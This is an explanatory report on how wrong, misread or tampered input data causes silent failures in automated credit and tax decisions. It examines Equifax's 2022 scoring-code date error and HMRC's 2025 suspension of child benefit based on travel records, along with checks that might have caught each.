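# Tampered and Unrecognised Input Data in Automated Financial and Tax Decisions

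## How automated decisions in finance and tax depend on their input data

An automated financial or tax decision is one that software makes from stored records with little or no human review of the individual case. Lenders use such software to score loan applications, card companies to flag suspect payments, trading firms to place orders, and tax and benefit offices to release refunds or suspend payments. The software may be a statistical model trained on past cases (machine learning), a fixed rule written by officials, or a program that matches one database against another. Each relies on input data, the values that describe the person, payment or claim, and usually has no access to the facts behind those values.

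It is hard to establish how often the values are wrong, but US consumer credit offers some of the better evidence. The files of the three large credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, are the main information source for millions of lending decisions, according to *Consumer Credit Reporting Data*, a guide for economists. A Federal Trade Commission study, cited in Consumers Union's *Errors and Gotchas* (2014), found that about one consumer in five had an error on a credit report. That figure is more than a decade old, and newer figures count complaints, which are not verified errors. Credit reporting accounted for over 90% of all complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, in 2024, up from 46% in 2016, according to Georgetown University's *Credit Reporting* (2025). Inaccurate information was the most common grievance, at 37%.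 Complaints reached a record in 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026). The rise may be partly due to easier filing.

### From source record to action

This section uses two invented people as examples, a woman in the United States who applies for a car loan and a man who claims a refund of overpaid income tax. The tax procedure is simplified because authorities differ.

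A borrower's credit file starts with reports from her existing lenders, known as furnishers, on what she owes, her credit limits and whether she pays on time. A tax refund claim starts with the employer's payroll records, which show wages and tax withheld, and the return the taxpayer fills in. A clerk can post a payment to the wrong account, and a taxpayer can make up the amount withheld. The CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights Consumer Reporting Special Edition, Issue 20 (Fall 2019)* (2019) points out that wrong information from furnishers can affect a consumer's access to credit, or even to a new bank account.

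Lenders then send their records to the credit bureaus in a shared layout, Metro 2, and the bureaus run quality checks on the files. The CFPB described this process in a 2012 paper on the credit reporting system. Employers similarly send payroll files to the tax authority. A program that handles these files can cut off a digit, shift a column, load the same file twice or write a default value where the sender left a blank. It can also lose a whole batch, which is hard to spot because a credit file that is missing a debt looks the same as the file of someone who never owed it.

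The bureau then decides whose file a record belongs to, a step called matching. Bureaus can attach data to the wrong person, for example when people share a common name, according to *Consumer Reporting Agencies* from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress. The CFPB, a US regulator, took the view in *Fair Credit Reporting; Name-Only Matching Procedures* (2021) that matching on first and last name alone falls short of the accuracy that federal law requires. A tax authority generally has a taxpayer number to work with, which helps, but a false claim filed with a stolen number will still match a real person's record.

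Software usually bases its decisions on variables computed from the raw records. For a loan, these might include the share of her card limit that an applicant uses or the months since her last missed payment. For a tax refund, the variable is the tax withheld minus the tax due. Each formula relies on assumptions about units, dates and what a blank means. Credit bureau files contain no income or asset data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Consumer and Credit Reporting, Scoring, and Related Policy Issues* (2015), so the lender has to get the applicant's income from another source, often the application form, and join it to the file. If the form asks for monthly pay and the formula requires annual pay, the software will treat her income as one-twelfth of its actual amount.

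The system applies a score or a rule only after these steps. The lender's model turns the variables into a score and compares it with a cut-off. The tax authority's rule might release the refund if the withholding on the return matches the employer's record and the amount is below some limit. Most errors at this stage come from earlier steps, although a model can also wrongly score a kind of applicant that was absent from its training data.

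The last step is the action, such as a refusal letter or a bank transfer. Some actions are easier to undo than others. A refused applicant can dispute her file and apply again, but money sent to a fraudster may never be recovered. Actions also create new source records. Her application may appear on her credit file as an enquiry, and the next lender's model may count it against her.

Some of the best-known failures involve no machine learning. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, used data matching when it stopped child benefit in 2025 based on travel records, and Denmark's tax authority paid dividend tax refunds on false claims without using a learned model. These cases are still relevant to AI systems because a model replaces only the score-or-rule step. The records reach it through the same transfers, matches and formulas, with the same errors in them. Written rules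 are easier to audit, since an auditor can see which fact a rule depends on and ask whether it holds, whereas a model with several hundred inputs depends on all of them. Machine learning also adds a vulnerability that fixed rules lack. The U.S. Treasury argued in *Managing Artificial Intelligence Specific Cybersecurity Risks In The Financial Services Sector* (2024) that AI systems are more vulnerable to attacks on data than traditional software because they depend on the data used to train and test them.

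### Four ways the input can fail

Input data can fail a decision system in four ways, which call for different remedies:

- Accident corrupts the data. A date error changes people's credit scores, as at Equifax in 2022.
- The data is accurate but means something other than the system assumes. A travel record shows that a parent flew out of the country, and the benefit office takes it to mean that she has emigrated.
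- Someone falsifies the data on purpose. A claimant submits a forged driving licence to draw unemployment benefit in another person's name.
- The data is unlike anything the builders provided for. A model that learned house prices in a rising market has to price houses in a falling one. The technical term is an out-of-distribution input, and a change over time in the kind of data a system receives is a distribution shift, or drift.

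Accurate data with the wrong meaning is the easiest of these to overlook, since every digit is as the sender wrote it. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of an upstream supplier that switches a distance field from miles to kilometres while the model goes on treating the numbers as miles. The agencies classify this as drift. Their rule of thumb is that gradual change suggests drift and abrupt change suggests an attacker. But a change of units can happen overnight without an attack, so an abrupt change is a good reason to investigate but is not enough to identify the cause.

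Deliberate falsification can take the form of data poisoning or tampering at decision time. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. Data poisoning happens during training, when the attacker controls part of the data from which the model learns. At the deployment stage, the attacker alters the input on which the trained model decides. An adversarial input is one altered to make a model decide wrongly.

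An applicant who overstates her income affects only her own case, and correcting the field fixes it. But if someone adds a thousand invented, fully repaid loans to the lender's historical records, the next version of the model will underestimate the risk of lending to anyone who resembles the invented borrowers, including people whose own applications are accurate. The lender would have to find the false records, remove them and retrain the model. Poisoning training data can be inexpensive. The NSA guidance describes how an attacker can buy expired web domains that a published list of training images still links to, and then replace the images. For one such collection, effective control cost as little as $60. But a bank's loan history is not public, and reaching it would normally take an insider, a break-in or a compromised supplier.

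Tampering with data at decision time can be crude. Vassilev and colleagues recount that ID.me, a face recognition service that US state agencies used to verify benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to get past its checks by deception in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, held up pictures or videos of others, or used deepfakes. A New Jersey man later used wigs to get fake driving licences past the service, in what prosecutors described as a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Lying on a form is even simpler, and it works against fixed rules as well as models.

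Both official texts cover only part of the field. The NIST taxonomy excludes accidental flaws, and the joint guidance mentions unintentional errors and duplicates but focuses on securing data against attackers.

### Why no alarm sounds

A silent failure is a wrong decision that produces no error message or alert. In the invented scorecard below, one lost digit is enough to cause one. The lender adds up points for four fields and refuses any applicant with fewer than 600. Applicants get 180 points for using less than 30% of their card limit, 120 for using 30% to 75%, and 60 for using more. During transfer, a column too narrow for five digits cut the first digit from one applicant's card limit, turning $12,000 into $2,000.

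| Field | Correct record | Points | Record with the lost digit | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments, past two years | 0 | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| Card balance and limit | $1,800 of $12,000 (15%) | 180 | $1,800 of $2,000 (90%) | 60 |
| Age of oldest account | 11 years | 160 | 11 years | 160 |
| Credit applications, past six months | 1 | 90 | 1 | 90 |
| Total | Approve | 640 | Refuse | 520 |

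Every value in the second record is well formed. Many cards have a $2,000 limit, and many people use 90% of their limit. Software stops with an error when it cannot carry out a step, for instance when it finds letters in a number field. Here it can carry out every step, and its addition is correct. A trained model also returns a number for any well-formed set of values.

The score also gives no indication that its input data is wrong. A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay *if* the fields are right, and the scorecard never computes the chance that they are. A wrong score can even look less borderline than the correct one. Here, the correct total is 40 points above the cut-off and the corrupted total is 80 points below it. A lender that sends borderline cases to a human reviewer, say those between 580 and 620, would not send this one.

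The outcome can in principle expose a bad decision later. If a lender approves a loan, it learns over months or years whether the borrower repays. If it refuses, it generally never learns whether the applicant would have repaid. In tax, a wrongly paid refund is discovered when somebody audits it, and a wrongly stopped benefit when the family complains. A system's measured accuracy can therefore be good on the cases whose outcomes are known while errors accumulate among the rest. Finding these errors depends heavily on disputes, which don't always get a proper investigation. In the figures from Georgetown University, poor investigation of disputes by companies and credit bureaus accounts for a further 19% of credit reporting complaints.

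### What each check can establish

Terminology in this area varies. In early 2026 the U.S. Treasury issued a shared AI lexicon for finance, explaining in *Treasury Releases Two New Resources to Guide AI Use* that inconsistent terminology had hindered oversight. The five terms that matter most here are easiest to explain with the lost digit.

Data integrity is the property that data is complete, unaltered and correct for the use made of it. Engineers often mean only the "unaltered" part, and that part they can test well. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing a single digit changes the code. If the sender and the receiver compute different codes, something changed on the way. This would have caught the lost digit, provided the sender computed the code before the digit went missing. Had the lender's own export program cut it off first, the hash would have matched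 perfectly, and the bureau would have held a faithful copy of a wrong number. (The word has another use in the NIST taxonomy, where an "integrity violation" is an attack that forces a system to misperform, whatever the state of its data.)

Provenance is a verifiable record of where data came from and what has happened to it since. The NSA guidance recommends keeping it in a signed log that lets users add entries but not change past ones. With such a log, an investigator could trace the $2,000 back to the program that wrote it. Provenance cannot establish that data is true, because a forged claim can have a complete history. The agencies make this point about content credentials, signed metadata attached to a media file, which help to show where the file came from but not whether its content is true.

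Input validation covers the checks that a system runs on data before making a decision. The simplest is a format check, which tests whether a record is well formed. The $2,000 limit passes this check. A logical check compares fields with each other. The CFPB's *Fair Credit Reporting; Facially False Data* (2022) called on credit bureaus to keep out logically inconsistent information. State AG Report's *CFPB Issues Opinion On "Clearly False" Consumer Report Data* gives the example of an account marked as paid in full that still shows a balance due. The CFPB (2025) has since withdrawn many of its guidance documents, so this opinion and the one on name matching may not reflect its current policy. The $2,000 limit also passes a logical check because the balance is below it. Comparing it with last month's $12,000 limit would raise a flag, but lenders do sometimes cut limits, so the flag alone would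 not show whether the change was real.

Confirming a record requires corroboration, which means comparing it with an independent source before acting on it. For a card balance, that source could be the card company's own ledger or the applicant's latest statement. The source must be independent because agreement between two bureaus on a $2,000 balance is weak evidence if both received the same faulty file. Similarly, an employer's payroll record does not corroborate a refund claim if the claimant also controls the employer.

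Abstention means declining to decide automatically and passing the case to a person or a further check. It does not establish whether the data are correct, and it needs a trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages (fake websites that harvest passwords) that sends inputs its model marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, most of them made with simple tricks such as cropping or blurring an image. This supports abstention, but the count excludes any altered pages that the model classified with confidence. For the loan, the sudden fall in the recorded limit would be a better trigger than the score. The reviewer would also need information the software did not have, because a person who sees only the same $2,000 limit will refuse the loan too.

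## Equifax, 2022: a date error that changed credit scores

For about three weeks in the spring of 2022, the credit bureau Equifax sold lenders wrong credit scores because of an error in the software that computes the scoring models' variables from raw credit files. The error did not affect the files or the models themselves. The fullest official account is the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2025), to which Equifax agreed without admitting or denying the findings.

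On 17 March 2022 Equifax changed the code on its Online Model Server, which calculates credit scores. From then on, some date-based variables, which the industry calls attributes, counted from a fixed date instead of the current one. National Mortgage Professional's *Equifax Telling Lenders Of Potential Errors In Credit Scores* (2022), citing a source in the credit resale business, gives two examples: the number of credit enquiries within one month and the age of the oldest account. Scoring models, such as FICO's, then used the wrong values for these attributes. Equifax also sold some of the attributes directly, so lenders that used them in their own models could get wrong scores too.

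The CFPB described the faulty lines as "test code" that Equifax had introduced into a production environment, the live system that serves customers. It did not explain in its order what the code was for. Testers often set a constant date so that a score that depends on today's date comes out the same each time they run a test. Equifax may have left such a setting in the release by mistake, which would produce this fault, but this is a guess.

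### How a fixed date lowers a score

The invented scorecard from the lost-digit example shows the effect. It gives 210 points for no missed payments in the past two years; suppose it gives 140 for one. A new applicant missed a card payment on 25 March 2020, has paid on time ever since and applies for a loan on 1 April 2022. His other three fields earn the same points as before. The order does not include the fixed date, so this example assumes it was 17 March 2022, the day of the release.

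| | Current date | Fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| Software counts back from | 1 April 2022 | 17 March 2022 |
| Two-year window begins | 1 April 2020 | 17 March 2020 |
| Missed payments in the window | 0 | 1 |
| Points for missed payments | 210 | 140 |
| Points for the other fields | 430 | 430 |
| Total (cut-off 600) | 640, approve | 570, refuse |

The missed payment is just over two years old and should no longer count. But measured from the fixed date, it is eight days short of two years, so it is counted. The file has the right date for the missed payment, and the model awards the right number of points for one missed payment.

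A fixed date can also raise a score. Someone who applied for four credit cards in the last week of March would look like a safer borrower, because a count that ends on 17 March leaves out all four applications.

### How many scores changed

The published counts look inconsistent mainly because they measure different things. The largest comes from a class action that Equifax agreed to settle in 2026, summarised in Orrick's *Court grants preliminary approval of $100M FCRA class settlement* (2026). The company's own figure comes from its statement (Equifax, 2022).

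| People | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 million | Any difference in a score or attribute that Equifax reported to a third party | Orrick |
| Over 600,000 | Scores at least 10 points too low | CFPB |
| Fewer than 300,000 | Scores that shifted by 25 points or more | Equifax |
| 139,000 | Scores at least 25 points too low | CFPB |

The last two rows probably differ because a "shift" can be an increase or a decrease. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) reported that the error moved scores in both directions, whereas the CFPB counted only decreases. If both figures describe the same group of consumers, subtracting one from the other suggests that up to about 160,000 people had a score at least 25 points too high. These people had little reason to complain, and their lenders may have underestimated the risk. The estimate is rough because Equifax gave a maximum, not an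 exact count.

These counts come from Equifax's own analysis and may be low. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Assurance of Voluntary Compliance* (2024), a settlement with the state, puts the number of Pennsylvanians with lowered scores at about 51,000. It says this estimate excludes an unknown number of "soft" enquiries, which are credit checks that do not appear on a person's report.

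Nobody has published a count of changed lending decisions. Equifax said only a small number of the people whose scores shifted may have received a different decision, while the CFPB said thousands may have received worse credit terms. Each lender sets its own cut-offs, so the number of changed decisions could not be calculated from the scores alone.

### Why lenders did not notice

According to National Mortgage Professional's source, Equifax told resellers that about 88% of mortgage scores from the affected server had not changed. Fewer than 9% had changed by 10 points or less, fewer than 3% by 11 to 20 points and fewer than 1% by more than 20. Loan officers therefore nearly always saw a plausible score. The lender often had no earlier score for the same person, and another bureau's score could not have confirmed an error, because bureaus hold somewhat different records and their scores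 normally differ slightly. US bank guidance on model risk covers vendor data, but a lender can test only what the vendor discloses.

Borrowers were no better placed to find the error. Equifax advised consumers to check their credit reports regularly, but it also stated that the coding issue had not affected the information in those reports. That appears to be correct for this error, so checking the reports could not have exposed it. A credit report shows when a payment was late, but not whether the scoring software still counts it. To find the fault, someone would have had to compare the report with the attributes and notice, for example, that the report showed two recent enquiries and the attribute showed none. A lender that bought both could have done this for a sample of applicants.

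Equifax began to investigate on 22 March, five days after the release, according to the Pennsylvania agreement, which does not give the reason. Equifax partly fixed the error on 6 April and fully on 8 April, which explains why sources disagree about the end date. Lenders kept receiving wrong scores in the meantime. They first heard of the problem around 20 May, according to National Mortgage Professional, about two months after the release and about six weeks after the repair. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many US mortgages from lenders, also depended on Equifax for the news. Fannie Mae wrote in a notice of 1 June, *Equifax Coding Error* (2022), that Equifax had "recently informed" it. An early warning would have let lenders hold back borderline refusals or order a second score.

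By June many of the loans had closed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac then told lenders that they need not reassess a mortgage solely because of the error, as TENA Companies reported. This spared lenders a great deal of work, but a borrower's chance of a correction then depended largely on the lender. Equifax offered to reimburse lenders and insurers that lowered a customer's rate to the correct level, and "dozens" did so, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Equifax Pays Penalty to Resolve Allegations that it Provided Inaccurate Consumer Reports*. The offer did not help applicants whom lenders had refused outright.

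### Duplicated debts in 46,400 files

Equifax made a second coding error in March 2022 that, unlike the first, changed credit files. In 46,400 files, it duplicated some collection entries, which record debts that have gone to a debt collector. Consumers had already disputed the entries that were duplicated.

Equifax corrected the code on 12 April but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, according to the CFPB. While removing them, it found 10,000 more that its systems had generated since the start of 2020. The duplicates took longer to fix because each one stays in the file until somebody finds and deletes it. Correcting the code was enough to make the next score right, since the server computes attributes afresh for each request.

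A uniqueness check would have helped here, but none of the date checks would have. Before saving an entry, the system would look for another in the same file with the same collector, account number and amount. This is easy when a program has copied a record exactly. It is harder when a debt changes hands, because the new collector may report the same debt under another name and number. The CFPB criticised Equifax's matching rules because they could let a deleted debt back into a file when a different company reported it.

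### The duty of accuracy and the penalties

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the main US law on credit bureaus, requires a bureau to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" when preparing a report. The duty concerns procedures, so a wrong entry does not by itself prove a breach. The CFPB found that Equifax had breached this duty through both coding errors. In the case of the date error, it found that Equifax had inadequate procedures for updating the code that calculates and transmits consumer information. On this view, a bureau's legal duty of accuracy covers how it tests and releases software.

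Equifax argued in the class action that the duty does not cover scores. It maintained that this reading of the provision was not "objectively unreasonable", according to Duane Morris' *FCRA Class Action Survives Equifax’s Motion To Dismiss* (2023). The argument has some merit, because the law refers to information about an individual and a score is a prediction. But whether someone missed a payment in the past two years is a fact about that person, and the server got facts of this kind wrong. In September 2023 the judge let the FCRA claim proceed and rejected the negligence claim, according to Law360's *In Re*.

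The parties later settled for $100 million, with Equifax still denying liability. The plaintiffs' lawyers call it the largest settlement under the FCRA, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta’s Equifax to pay $100M after miscalculating credit scores* (2026). An equal split among four million people would be $25 each before legal fees, but only those who file a claim will receive a share. The judge gave preliminary approval on 17 August 2026. *Landmark $100 Million Settlement Reached in Equifax Credit Score Misreporting Class Action*, by Gibbs Mura, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gives 22 January 2027 as the date of the final hearing. If the judge approves the settlement then, the case will end without a trial on whether the accuracy duty covers scores.

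Regulators' penalties were smaller. The CFPB's $15 million penalty also covers poor investigation of disputes, the return of deleted entries to files and failures to block entries that resulted from identity theft. The order does not divide the sum among these failings, so the amount for the date error is unknown. The state settlements give a better idea of the penalty for that error. New York obtained $725,000 for about 76,000 residents whose scores had dropped, according to Orrick's *New York AG obtains $725K settlement from CRA* (2025), and Pennsylvania obtained $485,000 for its 51,000. Each comes to about $9.50 per person.

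### Checks that fit this error

Neither the CFPB's order nor the Pennsylvania agreement gives a cost for the checks that could have prevented the error. The remarks on cost here are general estimates.

Both documents rely mainly on **change control**, the steps that a code change must pass before it goes live. A colleague reads the code, tests run in an environment separate from the live system, and a committee approves risky changes. The CFPB requires a review, including by Equifax's Change Advisory Board, of any change "reasonably anticipated" to materially affect credit files or reports. Pennsylvania adds code review and training on keeping live and test systems apart.

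A reviewer who noticed a fixed date in scoring code would probably have stopped this release. A program can also search for such dates with very little effort. But the full review may never happen if the developer believes a change is routine and expects no effect on scores. It is safer to keep the test date out of the code and store it in a setting that exists only in the test environment. The main drawbacks are extra work for developers and slower releases.

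**Re-scoring reference records** means that the bureau keeps a fixed set of credit files with known correct scores, runs them through the server after every change, and blocks the release if any score differs without an explanation. This check does not depend on anyone's expectations. Equifax did a similar analysis in 2022, after the event, comparing scores from the faulty period with scores simulated after the correction, according to the *Class Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), filed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia.

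The set would not have to be large. If a change alters 12% of scores, the chance that a random set of *n* files contains none of the altered ones is 0.88 to the power *n*, or about 8% for 20 files and 0.2% for 50. But this assumes that the test uses a date on which the fault shows. If the date fixed in the code was the day of release, a test on that day would find almost nothing, because the fixed date and the current date would be the same. A test that sets its own date could fail the same way if it happened to use the date in the code. The bureau would therefore have to score each file as of several dates, some of them weeks ahead. The check would then almost certainly have caught the error. Computing time costs little, and most of the expense is in maintaining the set, because every intended change to a model alters the correct scores and someone has to approve the new ones.

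**Tests on derived variables** check the attributes before any model uses them. One test could check that a two-year count excludes a missed payment that is two years and one day old, and another that an account's age increases by one day overnight. Either test would have exposed the faulty code, provided that the tester could move the server's clock forward. Writing such tests for every attribute is laborious, but a single rule in the live system would have given much of the same protection. The system would record the date from which each attribute counts and withhold the score if that date was not the date of the request. This rule needs one comparison per score, and it would have raised an alarm by the second day whatever the fixed date was. It would not catch an attribute that is wrong for another reason, such as a default value in place of a blank.

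The easiest check for lenders to run themselves would have been to compare score distributions before and after a release, using a common measure of change such as the population stability index. This check would probably have missed the error. Even if every change in the mortgage figures had been downwards and the largest changes had averaged 50 points, the average score would have fallen by at most about two points (9% × 10 + 3% × 20 + 1% × 50) on a scale from 300 to 850. The mix of loan applicants can shift the average by that much from one week to the next. In fact, some scores rose, which would have hidden part of the fall.

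The comparison becomes far more sensitive if the old and new code score the same applicants, because differences between applicants no longer affect it. One changed score in eight would be obvious within hours if the fixed date was an old one, or within days if it was the day of release. Only the bureau can do this, because it has both versions of the code. It would have to run two servers side by side for a few weeks and postpone the full release until the results agreed.

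## HMRC, 2025: travel records used to stop child benefit

Between August and October 2025 HMRC, the British tax authority, stopped child benefit for 23,794 claimants because flight records suggested that they had left the country. About 14,400 of them turned out to be eligible, according to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026). The National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, gives the fullest account of the case in its investigation, *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026).

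HMRC matched a list of claimants against passenger data from the Home office, the interior ministry, to find people who seemed to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. The matching involved no machine learning and broadly worked as designed, unlike the Equifax software, which computed wrong values from correct files. HMRC's mistake was to treat a missing return flight as enough evidence of emigration to stop a payment.

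### Why HMRC wanted travel data

Child benefit goes to about 6.9 million families and cost £13.3 billion in 2024–25. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but once HMRC has approved a claim for a newborn, it may not hear from the family again until the child turns 16. A parent who emigrates without telling HMRC can go on receiving the money for years. HMRC put fraud and error in the benefit at £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending, and unreported moves abroad are one of the most common causes. HMRC originally estimated that these moves alone cost £10 million to £30 million a year, and described that estimate as conservative.

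HMRC began talks with the Home Office in 2021, and by 2023 the two departments had settled on the Digital Economy Act as the legal basis for sharing travel data. The Home Office advised from the start that the data could not establish residence on its own and was only a starting point for enquiries. HMRC understood this and built extra checks into its pilot.

### What a flight record shows

Most of the data was Advance Passenger Information, the details that airlines must send to the Home Office before a journey. It records an intention to travel, so a person who cancels late or misses the flight can still appear in it. The UK collects border control data only when people enter, and not on the systems that the Home Office uses for sharing. The matching used only flights, so it missed returns by ferry, through the Channel Tunnel or across the Irish land border.

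Here are four invented parents:

| What the parent did | Flight out on record | Flight back on record | Has she emigrated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to Spain | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cancelled a holiday in Spain at the last minute | Yes | No | No |
| Flew from Belfast to Spain and came home through Dublin | Yes | No | No |
| Flew to France and came home by ferry | Yes | No | No |

The records are identical, so checking the flight data alone could not distinguish the first parent from the others. Most of these entries accurately record what an airline sent, but they don't show where somebody lives. The National Audit Office also found some errors, including travel records attached to the wrong person.

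The Detail's *Calls for inquiry as faulty Home Office data leaves thousands* describes two claimants who never took their planned trips. Sharna Vincent had booked a family trip to Portugal for October 2023 but could not go because of a serious illness. Two years later, HMRC wrote to tell her that it was stopping her child benefit. She told the helpline that she had worked for the same company for 30 years, to no effect. Jessica Paine, a university lecturer, lost her payments over a postponed work trip to Mexico for which she had never checked in. She had since been in and out of the country three times, but HMRC told her it had no record of that. Those records would have helped her, because a flight out of Britain in 2025 would show that she had been in the country.

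Northern Ireland had the most obvious gap. According to Marks, HMRC stopped payments to 826 claimants there, of whom 744 (90%) were eligible. But those 744 were only about 5% of all the eligible people affected, so closing this gap alone would not have prevented most of the errors.

It is not known how often the travel data is wrong, and the National Audit Office did not assess its quality. John Vine, a former chief inspector of borders and immigration, told The Detail that poor record keeping had been a recurring theme of his annual reports. The inspectorate's report of September 2025 called Home Office data "often incomplete, inconsistent, or simply wrong", though this referred to the department's data in general.

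### From the pilot to the rollout

HMRC ran the pilot between March and December 2024. It sent the Home Office details of a random sample of 200,000 claimants, and the Home Office flagged 4,262 who appeared to have been out of the UK for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 of these for reasons such as a death or an existing enquiry. Experienced staff then looked up the other 4,183 in Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers report wages and deduct tax, and removed 527 who still seemed to be working in the UK. HMRC suspended payment for the remaining 3,656 and asked them for evidence of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit enquiries.

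This was a good result, and the cross-government board that oversees such data sharing recommended a wider rollout. But HMRC had already changed the procedure. At a workshop in May 2025, operations staff, analysts and policy staff decided to drop the upfront payroll check and lengthen the form for many claimants. HMRC did not tell the board, whose approval covered sharing the data but not what HMRC did with it afterwards. No senior official was responsible for the whole project, and nobody formally assessed the risk of the changes. HMRC therefore went ahead relying on a 61% rate it had measured with the payroll check in place.

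HMRC moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, by which time the claimant had already lost her payments, because of staffing. It had planned to use experienced staff from its tax credits work, but they were not available in time, so it took on temporary staff. Reading payroll records takes some judgement, because a person may have gaps in employment, draw a company pension, work for a foreign employer or be a director of her own company. HMRC considered this too complicated for the new staff.

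The form for people who had travelled to the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) grew from five or six pages to 14, with more than 70 questions. HMRC had learned in the pilot that it needed more information to confirm claims under the Brexit Withdrawal Agreement, which lets some people keep child benefit after moving to Europe. But it sent the longer form, which it had not tested, to everyone who had travelled to these countries, whatever their nationality. It believes they were the majority of claimants in the rollout, although it could not give a number.

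HMRC also asked for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, bank statements and a summary from the family doctor. A parent who never travelled has no return ticket to send. Requests that are hard to meet also affect the accuracy of the data, because a parent's reply is the best chance of correcting a false match. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply, so an eligible parent who gave up on the form would have counted as ineligible.

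### The longer window

The third change was that the Home Office looked for absences in the previous five years, rather than the previous 12 months as in the pilot. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not planned this and discovered it only after the rollout had begun. The data-sharing agreement allowed either period. The match rate, the share of claimants for whom the Home Office found a long absence, was about the same as in the pilot, so HMRC saw nothing unusual.

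A steady match rate is surprising here, since a window five times as long should normally find more absences. Something else must have lowered the rate, perhaps a different mix of claimants, but the auditors do not explain it. These invented figures show how the total can stay the same:

| Matches per 100,000 claimants | 12-month window | Five-year window |
|---|---|---|
| Left within the past year | 2,000 | 800 |
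| Left one to five years ago | 0 | 1,200 |
| Total | 2,000 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) |

A count by year of departure, or the earliest departure date in the file, would immediately show that the second batch differs from the first. The bottom row alone does not show this. A program can check the earliest date in one line of code if somebody has written down what it should be. Monitoring for distribution shift applies the same idea to a trained model's inputs.

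An old absence is weaker evidence that someone lives abroad now, because they have had more time to come home by a route the data doesn't cover. HMRC even opened enquiries about children who had not been born when the parent was supposedly away. Vincent's cancelled trip was two years old when HMRC wrote to her, and Paine's was about 18 months old. The pilot's 12-month window would probably have excluded both.

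HMRC was slow to notice the effect on claimants because it tracked complaints about child benefit as a whole, and these did not rise. The 14,400 wrongly suspended claims were only about 0.2% of all families receiving the benefit, so complaints about them could easily go unnoticed in the total. The number of calls from people under enquiry, as a share of open enquiries, was a more useful measure. It rose from 8% in the week of 22 September to 13% a week later and 19% in early November. HMRC recognised the problem around the middle of October and stopped opening enquiries at the end of the month. It opened about 9,800 enquiries, roughly 40% of the total, in the two weeks from 13 October.

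### What the payroll check was worth

Suppose *E* of *N* matched people are eligible, and an upfront check clears *c* of those eligible people before payment stops. The share of suspensions that are wrong is then (*E* − *c*)/(*N* − *c*), compared with *E*/*N* without the check. The figures below come from the National Audit Office, except for the last two rows, which are calculated with the formula.

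| | Pilot | Rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated (*N*) | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Eligible claimants among them (*E*) | 1,938 | 14,156 |
| Cleared by the payroll check (*c*) | 527 | 5,327 |
| Wrong suspensions without an upfront check | 46% | 59% (actual) |
| Wrong suspensions with an upfront check | 39% (actual) | 48% |

In the rollout, HMRC ran a simplified payroll check only after it had stopped the payments. Checking first would have spared 5,327 people, more than a third of those whose payments it wrongly stopped, but the other 8,829 would still have lost theirs. This assumes that everyone the check cleared was eligible, which is probably not quite right. A person can live abroad and stay on a British payroll, and the simplified check was less strict than the one in the pilot.

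Removing the check explains only part of the difference between the two stages. Even with the check, 48% of suspensions in the rollout would have been wrong, compared with 39% in the pilot. HMRC says this is because, from late October, it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. The auditors agree that this probably made it easier to pass. The longer window may also have contributed, but nobody has published a separate estimate of its effect.

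Payroll data is a good check on the flight data because the two are independent, so an airline's mistake cannot create a payslip. A recent payslip is good evidence that someone lives in the UK, but the lack of one shows very little. The check could not help Paine, who is self-employed, or a parent at home with small children. HMRC has looked at other sources, including border entry records, self-assessment tax returns and credit bureau data, but has not yet found one that reliably improves its judgement of who lives in the country.

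### Why the published figures disagree

In the pilot, HMRC found 2,245 people ineligible. That is a success rate of 61% of the 3,656 enquiries it opened, or 54% of the 4,183 matches it investigated, which include the people cleared by the payroll check. Only the 54% can be compared with the rollout's 38%, because the rollout figure also includes people whom a payroll check later cleared.

The rollout figures vary much more:

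| Date | Published figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Over 63%, then 71%, eligible | Interim results, with recording errors |
| March 2026 | 40% ineligible | All enquiries, after HMRC corrected its records |
| April 2026 | 38% ineligible, 59% eligible | All enquiries, with 3% undecided |
| June 2026 | "Over 8000" eligible claimants suspended | Apparently leaves out those cleared by the payroll check |
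| July 2026 | 39% ineligible | Closed cases only |

Vanakkam London's *ஆயிரக்கணக்கான பெற்றோரின் Child Benefit நிறுத்தம்* (2026), a report on a Tamil-language news site, gave the 63% figure, and GB News' *HMRC slammed for 'egregious error' as 71% wrongly accused* gave the 71%. The higher figure is consistent with the "more than 17,000 families" in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), a summary of a letter to MPs, says HMRC later found it had counted cases it had assessed but never opened. In HMRC's corrected figures, the number of eligible people never exceeds 14,400, so 17,000 was too high.

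The early figures were also misleading because of their timing. When GB News reported that HMRC had confirmed only about 5% of the cases as non-compliant, many were still open. The corrected monthly figures from Marks show the pattern:

| End of month | Cases closed | Share of closed cases found ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 11,800 | 8% |
| January 2026 | 18,100 | 27% |
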